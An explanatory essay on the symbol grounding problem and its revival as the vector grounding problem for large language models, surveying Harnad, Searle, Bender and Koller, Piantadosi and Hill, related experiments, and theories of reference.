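# The symbol grounding problem and the vector grounding problem for large language models

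## What is the symbol grounding problem, and would a robot body solve it?

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols could mean something to a system that handles them only by their shape. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named it in the late 1980s, and his paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is the standard statement of it. Harnad was challenging the theory that the mind is a symbol system and thinking is the manipulation of symbols, which had prevailed in cognitive science for several decades. If that theory is right, the symbols in a person's head must get their meaning from somewhere, and he argued that they could not get it from more symbols. The problem concerns theories of the mind more than engineering. Harnad saw no reason, for example, to demand that an automated dictionary understand its own entries.

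Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the problem in a new form. They learn mostly from text and compute over lists of numbers, yet they write fluently about horses, hamburgers and prime ministers. Some researchers answer Harnad's argument by saying that the relations among words can supply most of what a word means. Others answer that training might tie a network's internal states to the world.

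### Symbols and their meanings

A symbol system is a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules combine and recombine these tokens based only on their shape. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system systematically, so that the tokens and their combinations stand for objects or describe states of affairs.

Harnad counts a system as symbolic only if its rules are explicit. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but nothing inside it spells out that rule, so he does not count it as symbolic. His example of a symbol system in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 2003), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the earlier paper, is arithmetic. The numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of things, and the rules for adding use only the shapes of numerals, not what they stand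 for. Yet "1 + 1 = 2" comes out true when we read the numerals as numbers.

The numerals in a desk calculator and the words on a page have only extrinsic meaning, which comes from the people who interpret them. A person's thoughts have intrinsic meaning, so a thought about a horse is about a horse whether or not anybody interprets it. Harnad uses "grounding" to mean the capacity to pick out the things a symbol refers to without an outside interpreter to make the connection. He takes a word's meaning to be, roughly, the means of picking out its referent. "Tony Blair" and "Cherie Blair's husband" refer to the same man, but the description also provides a means of finding him. It contains further words, such as "husband", which need their own means of picking out referents, and at some point those means must consist of something other than words.

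### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

The philosopher John Searle had attacked the symbolic theory ten years earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). His example was the programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say that he did not, although the story doesn't state this, and Schank's programs could answer such questions too. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

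Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining that he is the system it describes. He pictures himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English that tell him which characters to hand out in response to the characters coming in. The rules identify characters by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and his output as the answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

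Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but still reject Searle's conclusion. According to the "systems reply", he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word refers to hamburgers.

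The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply by the philosopher David Cole. If people outside the room ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers that come out will not be Searle's own. Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a distinct mind with its own beliefs and memories, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about that mind. This seems fair. The thought experiment shows that the operator need not understand Chinese, but concluding that nothing understands Chinese requires a further premise that is obvious to Searle but not to his critics.

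Harnad sided with Searle here, but his own example does not depend on Searle being right. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. You look up a character and find a string of characters, then look up each of those and find more strings, and so on indefinitely. In the milder version, you are learning Chinese as a second language. That is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have done something very like it with ancient languages. Harnad points out that they succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world. They also use word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient culture was likely to write about. A decipherer who suspects that a tablet is a tax record can try readings such as "grain" and "cattle" because she knows what grain and cattle are.

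In the harder version, you must learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. You could still work out which characters tend to occur together, but with no meanings already in mind to match them to, you couldn't even guess what they mean. Harnad thinks this task is impossible, and that a purely symbolic mind would face the same one. In a footnote, he adds that the learner would do no better with the entire body of Chinese literature, including every computer program in it.

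### The robot reply

Children learn Chinese among the things it refers to, not from dictionaries, which suggests giving the computer a body. Searle had already considered this suggestion, known as the robot reply. It holds that a computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with.

Searle first observed that people who make the robot reply give up the theory he was attacking, because they accept that understanding takes more than manipulating formal symbols. He then imagined the room inside the robot, where some of the symbols the man receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors. The man does not know this, and only has more symbols to handle and more rules to follow.

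Harnad agreed that attaching a camera to a symbol manipulator would not solve the problem. But in *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories*, a post to an internet discussion group that summarised his forthcoming paper, Harnad (1986) argued that Searle had overlooked the difference between computation and transduction, which is a sensor's conversion of light, sound or pressure into some other form. A computer can simulate a sensor, but the simulation detects no light, just as a simulated aeroplane does not fly. The Chinese Room argument works only if the man can do everything the machine does by following rules for symbols, and he cannot detect light that way. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) therefore held that models of the mind that are not purely symbolic are immune to the argument.

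Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, turned the point into a dilemma for Searle. To show that a robot that behaves as if it could see does not really see, Searle has to do all of the robot's internal work himself and then report that he sees nothing. If he starts from the symbols that the sensors produce, he has left out part of the work, so it is unsurprising that he sees nothing, and Harnad says the systems reply would then be correct. If he replaces the sensors and looks at the objects himself, he sees them.

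Searle escapes this dilemma in *The Failures of Computationalism* with a thought experiment. He supposes that damage to his visual cortex has left him blind, but the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work. The robot uses those cells as its sensors, and he shuffles the symbols they produce until the robot announces in Chinese that it has just seen a big fat Buddha. He is doing all of the robot's work, including the sensing, yet he has seen nothing. He concludes that symbols from a sensor are still just symbols, and that an artificial mind would need causal powers equivalent to those of the brain, which neither behaviour nor sensors guarantee.

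The blind man looks like a good counterexample against a robot that has sensors at its surface and only manipulates symbols behind them, because standing in for the sensors is not enough for seeing. But Harnad's position does not depend on such a robot. He had already concluded in his 1986 summary that if the surfaces of the system cannot be symbolic, there is no reason why everything in between has to be symbolic either. If the deeper processing is also nonsymbolic, a rulebook for symbols cannot capture it, so the man in the room cannot take it over. Searle's thought experiment therefore fails to show that this mixed kind of robot understands nothing, though this failure does not establish that the robot understands something.

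### The total Turing test

Harnad proposed a test for whether a robot has the right kind of connection to the world. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had suggested that a computer should count as intelligent if nobody could tell it from a person in written conversation. Harnad compares this to having a pen-pal one never meets. To pass his own total Turing test, a robot must be able to do everything that real people can do among real objects and people, and do it indistinguishably from them. Such a robot could talk about a horse, and could also find it in a field and lead it home.

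One of his reasons is that too many different models could reproduce the same fragment of behaviour equally well. Harnad compares such "toy" models to laws of motion that hold only for some objects in some situations. One could invent any number of these laws, and most would be useless for finding the true ones. A model that has to account for more behaviour has fewer rivals. He also doubts that language is independent of the ability to get about in the world. Many species have that ability without language, but he knows of none that has language without it. And a machine might in principle pass the written test by mindless symbol manipulation alone, but it couldn't pass the total test that way because it would also need sensors and limbs.

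Dyer (1990), in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, maintained that Turing's original test was adequate and that computation could account for intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. Harnad replied that the abilities to see, handle, name and describe real objects matter at least as much for having a mind as the ability to correspond in writing, which depends on them. A stricter test could require a match with a human being down to the neurons and molecules, but Harnad thought that probably went too far. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later ranked the tests from toy fragments of human ability, through written conversation and robotic performance, to a match of internal workings.

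Passing the total test would not show whether the robot feels anything, because a robot that merely behaved as if it had experiences would produce the same observable evidence. Harnad notes that we are in the same position with other people, and we give them the benefit of the doubt because we cannot tell them apart from someone with a mind. In his 2003 account, grounding is necessary for meaning but may not be sufficient. A robot could live among us for a lifetime and pick out every horse correctly, yet have no experiences, in which case the word "horse" would mean nothing to it.

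Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objected that these claims conflict. If no behavioural test gives even probable grounds for attributing thought, a test of more behaviour is no better. This seems right as a criticism of using the total test to detect minds. It is a weaker objection to using the test to check for grounding in Harnad's narrower sense, since anyone can observe whether a robot picks out horses.

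### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad also sketched how a system might acquire the ability that his test demands. He started from two human abilities, which he called discrimination and identification. People discriminate when they tell one horse from another and judge how alike the two are. They identify when they call a horse a horse and not a mule.

For discrimination, the system needs *iconic representations*, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system lays one icon over another and registers how much they differ, which it can do without identifying the objects. Icons are no use for identification because there are too many of them and they shade into one another. For example, a horse seen head-on may look more like a mule seen head-on than like the same horse from the side.

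Identification therefore needs *categorical representations*, which are icons filtered down to the features that reliably separate members of a category from anything the system might confuse with them. The features needed depend on the alternatives the system has encountered, so Harnad calls them provisional. A system that had met only horses and giraffes could identify horses by neck length, but it would also need to check the ears once it met a mule. The category then gets a name, "horse".

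So far nothing here has the kind of meaning a sentence has. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and "horse" is only a response that the system reliably gives when horses are about. The names start to work as symbols when the system strings them together into descriptions. Suppose it has learned "horse" and "stripes" through its senses, and somebody now tells it:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

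A system that has never seen a zebra could recognise one from a description that uses words it already understands, such as "horse". "Horse" is grounded directly, through the senses, while "zebra" is grounded indirectly, through the words that describe it. Harnad thinks a system could build up the rest of a language by description if it had a basic stock of directly grounded names and a few logical words such as "not" and "all". He does not claim that "horse" must be in the basic stock, only that some set of words must be.

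The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" is "striped horse". This only gives someone learning Chinese from the dictionary alone two more symbols to look up, but anyone who can already recognize horses and stripes can use it to identify a zebra.

Harnad admits that his sketch doesn't explain how the features are found. He proposed using neural networks, which were then coming back into favour under the name of connectionism. A neural network consists of many simple units with connections of adjustable strength between them. When the network receives icons along with feedback on their names, a learning procedure adjusts the connections until it gets the names right, so nobody has to write down what distinguishes a horse from a mule. Harnad chose networks for their general ability to learn patterns, and because symbol systems could make up for their weakness. Following the philosophers Jerry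 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, he held that networks could not combine names systematically into propositions. Symbol systems could, but their symbols had no link to things. In his hybrid, the network connects names to things and the symbol system combines the names into propositions.

An old objection is that the network will find no feature common to all horses because none exists, just as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nothing is common to all games. Harnad replied that nobody had yet looked properly, and that the learning methods were too new to judge. Networks have since learned to name thousands of kinds of object in photographs. This supports his view that such categories can be learned from examples, but it does not settle whether the networks rely on features that every horse shares. Harnad regards the connection between the horse and its icon as purely causal and therefore unproblematic,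 while later critics object that such a scheme only links representations to other representations.

### The language model and the dictionary

Language models are also neural networks, but they receive text instead of the icons that Harnad's network received. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with the arbitrary number assigned to it in a fixed list. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so "bank" ends up with a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

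Training sets the numbers in the vectors and the strengths of the connections. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in text. Given "A zebra looks like a horse with", it might assign "stripes" a probability of 0.25. If the text continues with "stripes", the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.39, and the training procedure changes the network slightly to reduce it. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. Over trillions of tokens, words that appear in similar contexts, such as "horse" and "zebra", come to have similar vectors. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models compare answers and pick the better one, for example the more truthful, and further training makes similar answers more probable.

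Many current models also learn from images, but a model trained only on text seems to be in the position of Harnad's dictionary learner, given the whole library he describes in his footnote. It sees the word "horse" near words like "saddle", "gallop" and "mule", but it never sees a horse. It has more word statistics than any cryptologist ever had, but it lacks the cryptologist's first language. Preference tuning involves people who have seen horses, but the model receives only their judgements about pieces of text.

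The comparison is not exact, because a neural network is not a symbol system by Harnad's criteria, and he listed freedom from the symbol grounding problem among the advantages of networks. But the networks in his scheme took icons as input, and the shape of a horse icon depends on the shape of horses, unlike the shape of the token "horse". The problem therefore arises again for networks that learn from text. Because these networks compute over vectors rather than symbols, it is called the vector grounding problem.

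Language models trained only on text can now chat coherently about the objects in the world, which Harnad in 1991 found it hard to imagine a machine doing on the basis of nothing but "hearsay". He had earlier pointed to programs that described a scene sensibly but then failed to register that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room, and he took such mistakes as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. Language models seldom make that kind of mistake. Their fluency does not refute his dictionary argument, which was about meaning, but it does show that a learner can get much further with only the relations among words than he supposed.

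## Can words get meaning from their relations to other words?

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They call anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers intend to communicate with them. What speakers intend to communicate usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. Text contains only forms, so a learner who receives nothing else has no way to find out what the forms are connected to.

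### The octopus test

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

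Bender and Koller expect small talk to go well, since the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he cannot build the catapult and test it. He sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into his answer. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would then give himself away. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

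The prediction has not held up. Current chatbots give sensible advice about catapults and bears. Many of them have also learned from images, but GPT-3.5, which learned from text and from people's judgements of text, could already do this. Bender and Koller had argued that even a great deal of text would not be enough, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This was mistaken, because a network that has learned how words for materials, tools and forces go together can compose a reply to a message that nobody has sent before.

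The octopus example still supports the narrower claim that, if somebody handed him a coconut and a mango, he could not tell which was the coconut, even if he could give good advice about catapults. The wider conclusion, that he has learned no meaning at all, depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. They discuss programs that learn translation from separate texts in two languages, with no translations to copy. They write that if such programs matched ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they interpret success that way, it is hard to see what a text-only system could do that would count against them.

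### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference determines meaning. Many expressions mean something to us although they refer to nothing. For example, we understand "perpetual motion machine" well enough to explain why there are none, and we can discuss where the king of San Francisco would live although the city has no king.

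Reference does not seem to settle the meaning of ordinary nouns either. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass or make them too small to see, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so a list of known referents cannot fix the concept. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that the stamp's role fixes the concept. You pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with them.

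According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. A standard example is the equation f = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration, which relates the three terms without defining any of them separately. Someone who knows it can work out that a force of 6 newtons accelerates a mass of 2 kilograms by 3 metres per second every second, and that doubling the mass would halve the acceleration. Most people who can do this don't know what forces ultimately consist of, yet their thoughts about force are still meaningful. If concepts in general work like this, finding out what a language model means requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and looking at its training data or architecture is not enough.

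Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal these relations because human concepts produced it, just as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Text is a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts, roughly as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Such a projection can preserve more than one might expect. For example, the state of a swinging pendulum has two dimensions, position and velocity, but a record of its position alone is enough to recover both, since successive positions show how fast it is moving. Mathematicians have proved similar results for much more complicated systems. Piantadosi and Hill use these results as an analogy to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can work out from text.

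They do not claim that language models capture human concepts perfectly, or that reference plays no part in meaning. Reference is "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role. Like colour, it matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, so it lacks part of the role of "coconut". People who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the role of "water", but the word still meant something to them.

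Both sides therefore agree that the octopus could not find the coconut, but disagree about how much he lacks. Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that an expression can have meaning without a referent, but not that a system could have meanings if none of its expressions referred to anything. The individual words in "perpetual motion machine" have referents, which may be why we understand the phrase.

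### Colours and compass points

Experiments can test whether text preserves the structure of human concepts. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) did this with 18 common English colour words. They placed each word in a colour space where the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look to people. Then they took the words' vectors from three early language models and checked whether words with similar vectors named similar colours.

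When the colour words appeared in matched sentences, the model BERT scored 0.24 for agreement with how colours look, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.17. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Text therefore contained a little information about how colours look, and the word counts captured some of it.

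Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could work out what some words refer to after seeing examples of others. They represented each compass direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, whose position showed the direction. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, labelled grids for some directions, such as north and east, and then tested it on others, such as south and west. Its first answer was right 30% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing among the eight directions. The smaller models they tested did no better than guessing.

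GPT-3 might have memorised such grids from the internet, so the researchers also rotated the labels, for instance by calling the eastern side "north". GPT-3 still got 29% right. When they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations among the directions, it got 8%. GPT-3 was evidently using those relations, as Piantadosi and Hill would predict. But it did equally well whichever side was labelled "north", so it learned which way north is from the examples rather than from the relations.

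Bender and Koller imagined a related case, in which a system learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They thought it would be ridiculous to ask this system how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But according to *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), vision models and language models trained on separate data organise their vectors in similar ways. Earlier researchers had joined a vision model to a language model by training a single linear map between them, and the combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. Training the map requires some images paired with text, so this is not quite Bender and Koller's case, but it suggests that the two models already have most of what such a system needs before anyone connects them.

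The similarity is only partial. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models still match vision models better, as long as the image captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. But the match remains much weaker than the match between models of the same kind. Making a language model larger also improves the match slowly. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter language model scored 0.154 for its match with vision models, while a 109-million-parameter text model scored 0.184. The smaller model was trained with a different method and on text that accompanied images on the web, and either difference could explain its higher score. If the text was the reason, what people write about pictures preserves more of how things look than what they write in general.

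### How people and models rate words

Colour and direction are small, tidy domains, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered about 4,400 English words. It used existing ratings from several thousand people, who had scored words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or arousing a word is, did not ask about particular senses or movements. Six concerned the senses, including smell and touch, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. Four models from 2023 rated the same words. Because the models responded that they had no body, the researchers asked them how strongly human beings experience each thing.

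People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which the model did not do detectably worse than people.

| Model | Images in training | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
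| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone recovers much of the non-sensorimotor side of concepts but little of the sensorimotor side, and that training on images helps. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions most closely tied to vision. But GPT-4 is also a stronger model in other ways, and they found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. This makes it doubtful that images caused the difference.

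A model's poor ratings also do not prove that the information is missing from text. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and used simple regressions to predict those ratings from text-based word vectors. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average, less for taste and smell and more for sight and hearing. For comparison, their ratings correlated at 0.623 with an earlier set of human ratings for the nouns in both sets. Because the regressions were trained on human ratings, the result shows that the vectors contain the information but does not show that a model would use it unprompted.

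Further training can make a model use more of the information it already has about the senses and movement. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly English words relate to the senses and movement. The correlation between word similarities in the model's ratings and those in people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, while the English test included movement, so it seems unlikely that the model learned all this from the Dutch ratings alone. But training on the same kind of information as questions and answers hardly improved its ratings, so part of what the other versions learned was probably how to do the rating task.

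The result that is hardest to reconcile with Piantadosi and Hill's view comes from newer models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list what they associated with 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories, such as emotions and word associations, and compared how often each category came up for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other inner states. When the models rated words on 14 dimensions instead, the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing.

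A concept's role surely includes what it brings to mind, so the role of "justice" in these models differs from its role in people. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that they never claimed a perfect match and that meaning comes in degrees. That reply is consistent, but they do not say how similar two roles must be for the words to mean the same thing, so it is hard to say what result would count against their view.

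### One structure, many worlds

Even a perfect match of roles might not determine what the words are about. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all you know about three words is that "horses eat grass" and "saddles go on horses" are true. "Horses" could then stand for Paris, "grass" for Mars and "saddles" for the number seven. Both sentences would be true if "eat" stood for a relation that holds only between Paris and Mars, and "go on" for one that holds only between seven and Paris. Adding more sentences does not help, because one can always choose relations that make them all true, as long as there are enough objects.

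The obvious reply is that "eat" refers to eating, not to an arbitrary relation that pairs Paris with Mars. The philosopher David Lewis defended a similar view, that words refer to natural properties and relations in preference to arbitrarily grouped ones. This rules out the pairing of Paris with Mars, but only by adding a fact about the world to the relations among words.

Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment shows that natural candidates can also compete to be what a word refers to. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have had all the same thoughts about "water", but Putnam held that they were referring to different liquids. Two language models trained on the texts of the two planets from that time would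 be identical. Piantadosi and Hill would presumably say that "water" means much the same in both, since reference is only one aspect of its role. Putnam would say that this leaves out what the word refers to.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) applies the objection to "and", which looks like the easiest case for conceptual role theory because it refers to no object. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means "and" if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. But an electronic circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high has the same structure, and it may have nothing to do with truth. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it combines are already true or false.

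One can accept all this and keep conceptual role theory, because some versions count a concept's role in guiding action as part of its meaning. A person's concept of water leads her to a tap when she is thirsty, and her other concepts don't determine what comes out of it. This reply works for people and robots, but not for a model that only receives and produces text, because it takes no physical actions.

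### Definitions that go in circles

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) measured how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest from definitions. They treated each dictionary as a network with arrows from the words in a definition to the word it defines. They removed every word that no definition uses, such as "zebra" in most dictionaries, and repeated this until no such words were left. About 10% of the words remained. These words define each other in circles, as when "big" means "not small" and "small" means "not big". A learner must already know one of the words in a circle to break it, and the smallest set of words that breaks every circle was about 1% of the dictionary, or some 500 words out of 50,000. There are many such sets, so no particular 500 words are essential.

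Harnad thinks the learner has to ground those words directly to break the circles of definitions. A conceptual role theorist doesn't accept that the circles need breaking, since the terms in f = ma also depend on each other and are still meaningful. Language models also learn from far more than definitions. From ordinary text, a model can quickly learn that "big" goes with "elephant" and "small" with "mouse", which distinguishes "big" from "small" even if it does not connect either word to a size.

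The count in some ways supports both sides, since it suggests that a little contact with the world could give meaning to many words. Patel and Pavlick's compass experiment is a small example. But 1% is probably too low, because it is the share of words needed to define the rest, and a dictionary definition of "mule" may not be enough to pick one out in a field of horses.

### Ambiguous words and intentions

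Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Suppose that Sita sees something in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false. Her listeners' interpretation would make the sentence true, so what she said must depend on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else in another language. On their view, a model's outputs only seem meaningful because readers supply a meaning, as they would if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand.

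The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require need not be conscious plans. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that one of them led her to speak. They say a language model has only one vector for "bat". This is true of the vector the model first looks up, but later layers adjust it to the context, as they do with "bank", and the result affects what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that when a chatbot answers that bats are mammals that can fly, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means, but the adjusted vectors are a good reason to doubt this.

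Piantadosi and Hill had already argued that a model's words express an intention in one sense, because they come from internal states with a conceptual role. They also thought that models probably do some implicit planning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that vectors, like words, are open to endless interpretations, so even two separate states for "bat" need not be about animals and sports equipment. But this is Newman's problem again, which is not specific to ambiguity. A model can distinguish the two senses of "bat" using only relations among words, but for one of them to be about flying mammals, the model also needs whatever makes any internal state refer to something.

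## What would make a language model's internal states refer to the world?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a language model can be about dogs or elections when the model has only received text. People can interpret a vector as being about dogs, just as they interpret the numerals in a calculator. The vector grounding problem is whether it would still be about dogs if nobody interpreted it. They argue that some models, including models trained only on text, do have internal states that are about things in the world without anyone interpreting them. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published the final version in February 2026.

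Intrinsic meaning in this sense is a weaker property than the understanding that Searle said his Chinese Room lacked. Having it does not mean that a model understands language, knows anything or is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds, each of which connects a representation of "dog" to something different.

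| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | representations of how dogs look, sound or feel |
| Relational | representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. Relational grounding doesn't determine what any of the related words is about, as in Newman's problem. A chatbot that looks up dogs in a database finds more sentences, whose meaning also has to be explained. Two people deciding whether "dog" includes a neighbour's half-wolf must each already have some representation of dogs. A mental image of a dog is also a representation, so what makes it an image of a dog still has to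 be explained. The paper allows a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they support.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" defines referential grounding as whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. Its argument that this kind of grounding connects representations to the world is therefore partly true by definition. The argument identifies which kind of grounding to study, but the paper still has to explain what the connection consists of.

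"The Vector Grounding Problem" classifies Harnad's own solution as sensorimotor grounding, because it connects the word "horse" to icons of horses and to features extracted from them. The paper concludes that this does not solve even Harnad's original problem. If an icon is about a horse because it resembles one, then the resemblance would explain the reference, rather than the link between the word and the icon.

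This criticism of Harnad is not entirely fair, because a robot built to his plan seems to have both the causal connection and the history of learning that Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves go on to require. Horses cause its icons, and it learns from feedback to name horses. But Harnad did not explain what makes the icon about the horse rather than the pattern of light on the retina, which also causes it. Nor did he explain why it is an error to call a mule "horse", beyond the fact that the trainer would correct it.

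### Why information is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain reference using theories that philosophers developed for animals and people. These theories aim to show how meaning could arise in a world that once had none, so they can appeal only to relations that do not already involve meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from them. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution or learning must have kept it because it carries that information.

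A state carries information about something if the two are correlated because one causes the other. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. But smoke does not represent fire in the way a thought about fire does. If carrying information were enough, nearly everything would represent something, because every effect carries information about its cause. To represent something, a system also has to use the information, as a person does when they smell smoke and leave the building.

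Representations can be right or wrong, so a theory of representation also has to explain where the standard of correctness comes from. If someone sees smoke from a machine in a theatre and concludes that there is a fire, that conclusion is wrong, but the smoke itself can't be right or wrong.

### How a function makes error possible

The standard comes from the state's function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it. Learning can similarly give a state a function within a single lifetime.

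The edge-detecting neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, become active when an edge is in view. Other parts of the brain use their activity for tasks such as finding food. On this theory, evolution kept these neurons because their activity carried information about edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle, although most of its outline isn't there. Some of the neurons respond to the missing parts of the outline. Because their function is to detect edges, this response is a misrepresentation. If correlation were all that mattered, we could say instead that the neurons represent "an edge or a certain arrangement of wedges" and are right in both cases.

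A state can have a function that it rarely performs. An animal's predator detector may give mostly false alarms, because a false alarm harms the animal much less than a missed predator does. In the same way, a language model that makes factual mistakes could still have internal states that refer to the world.

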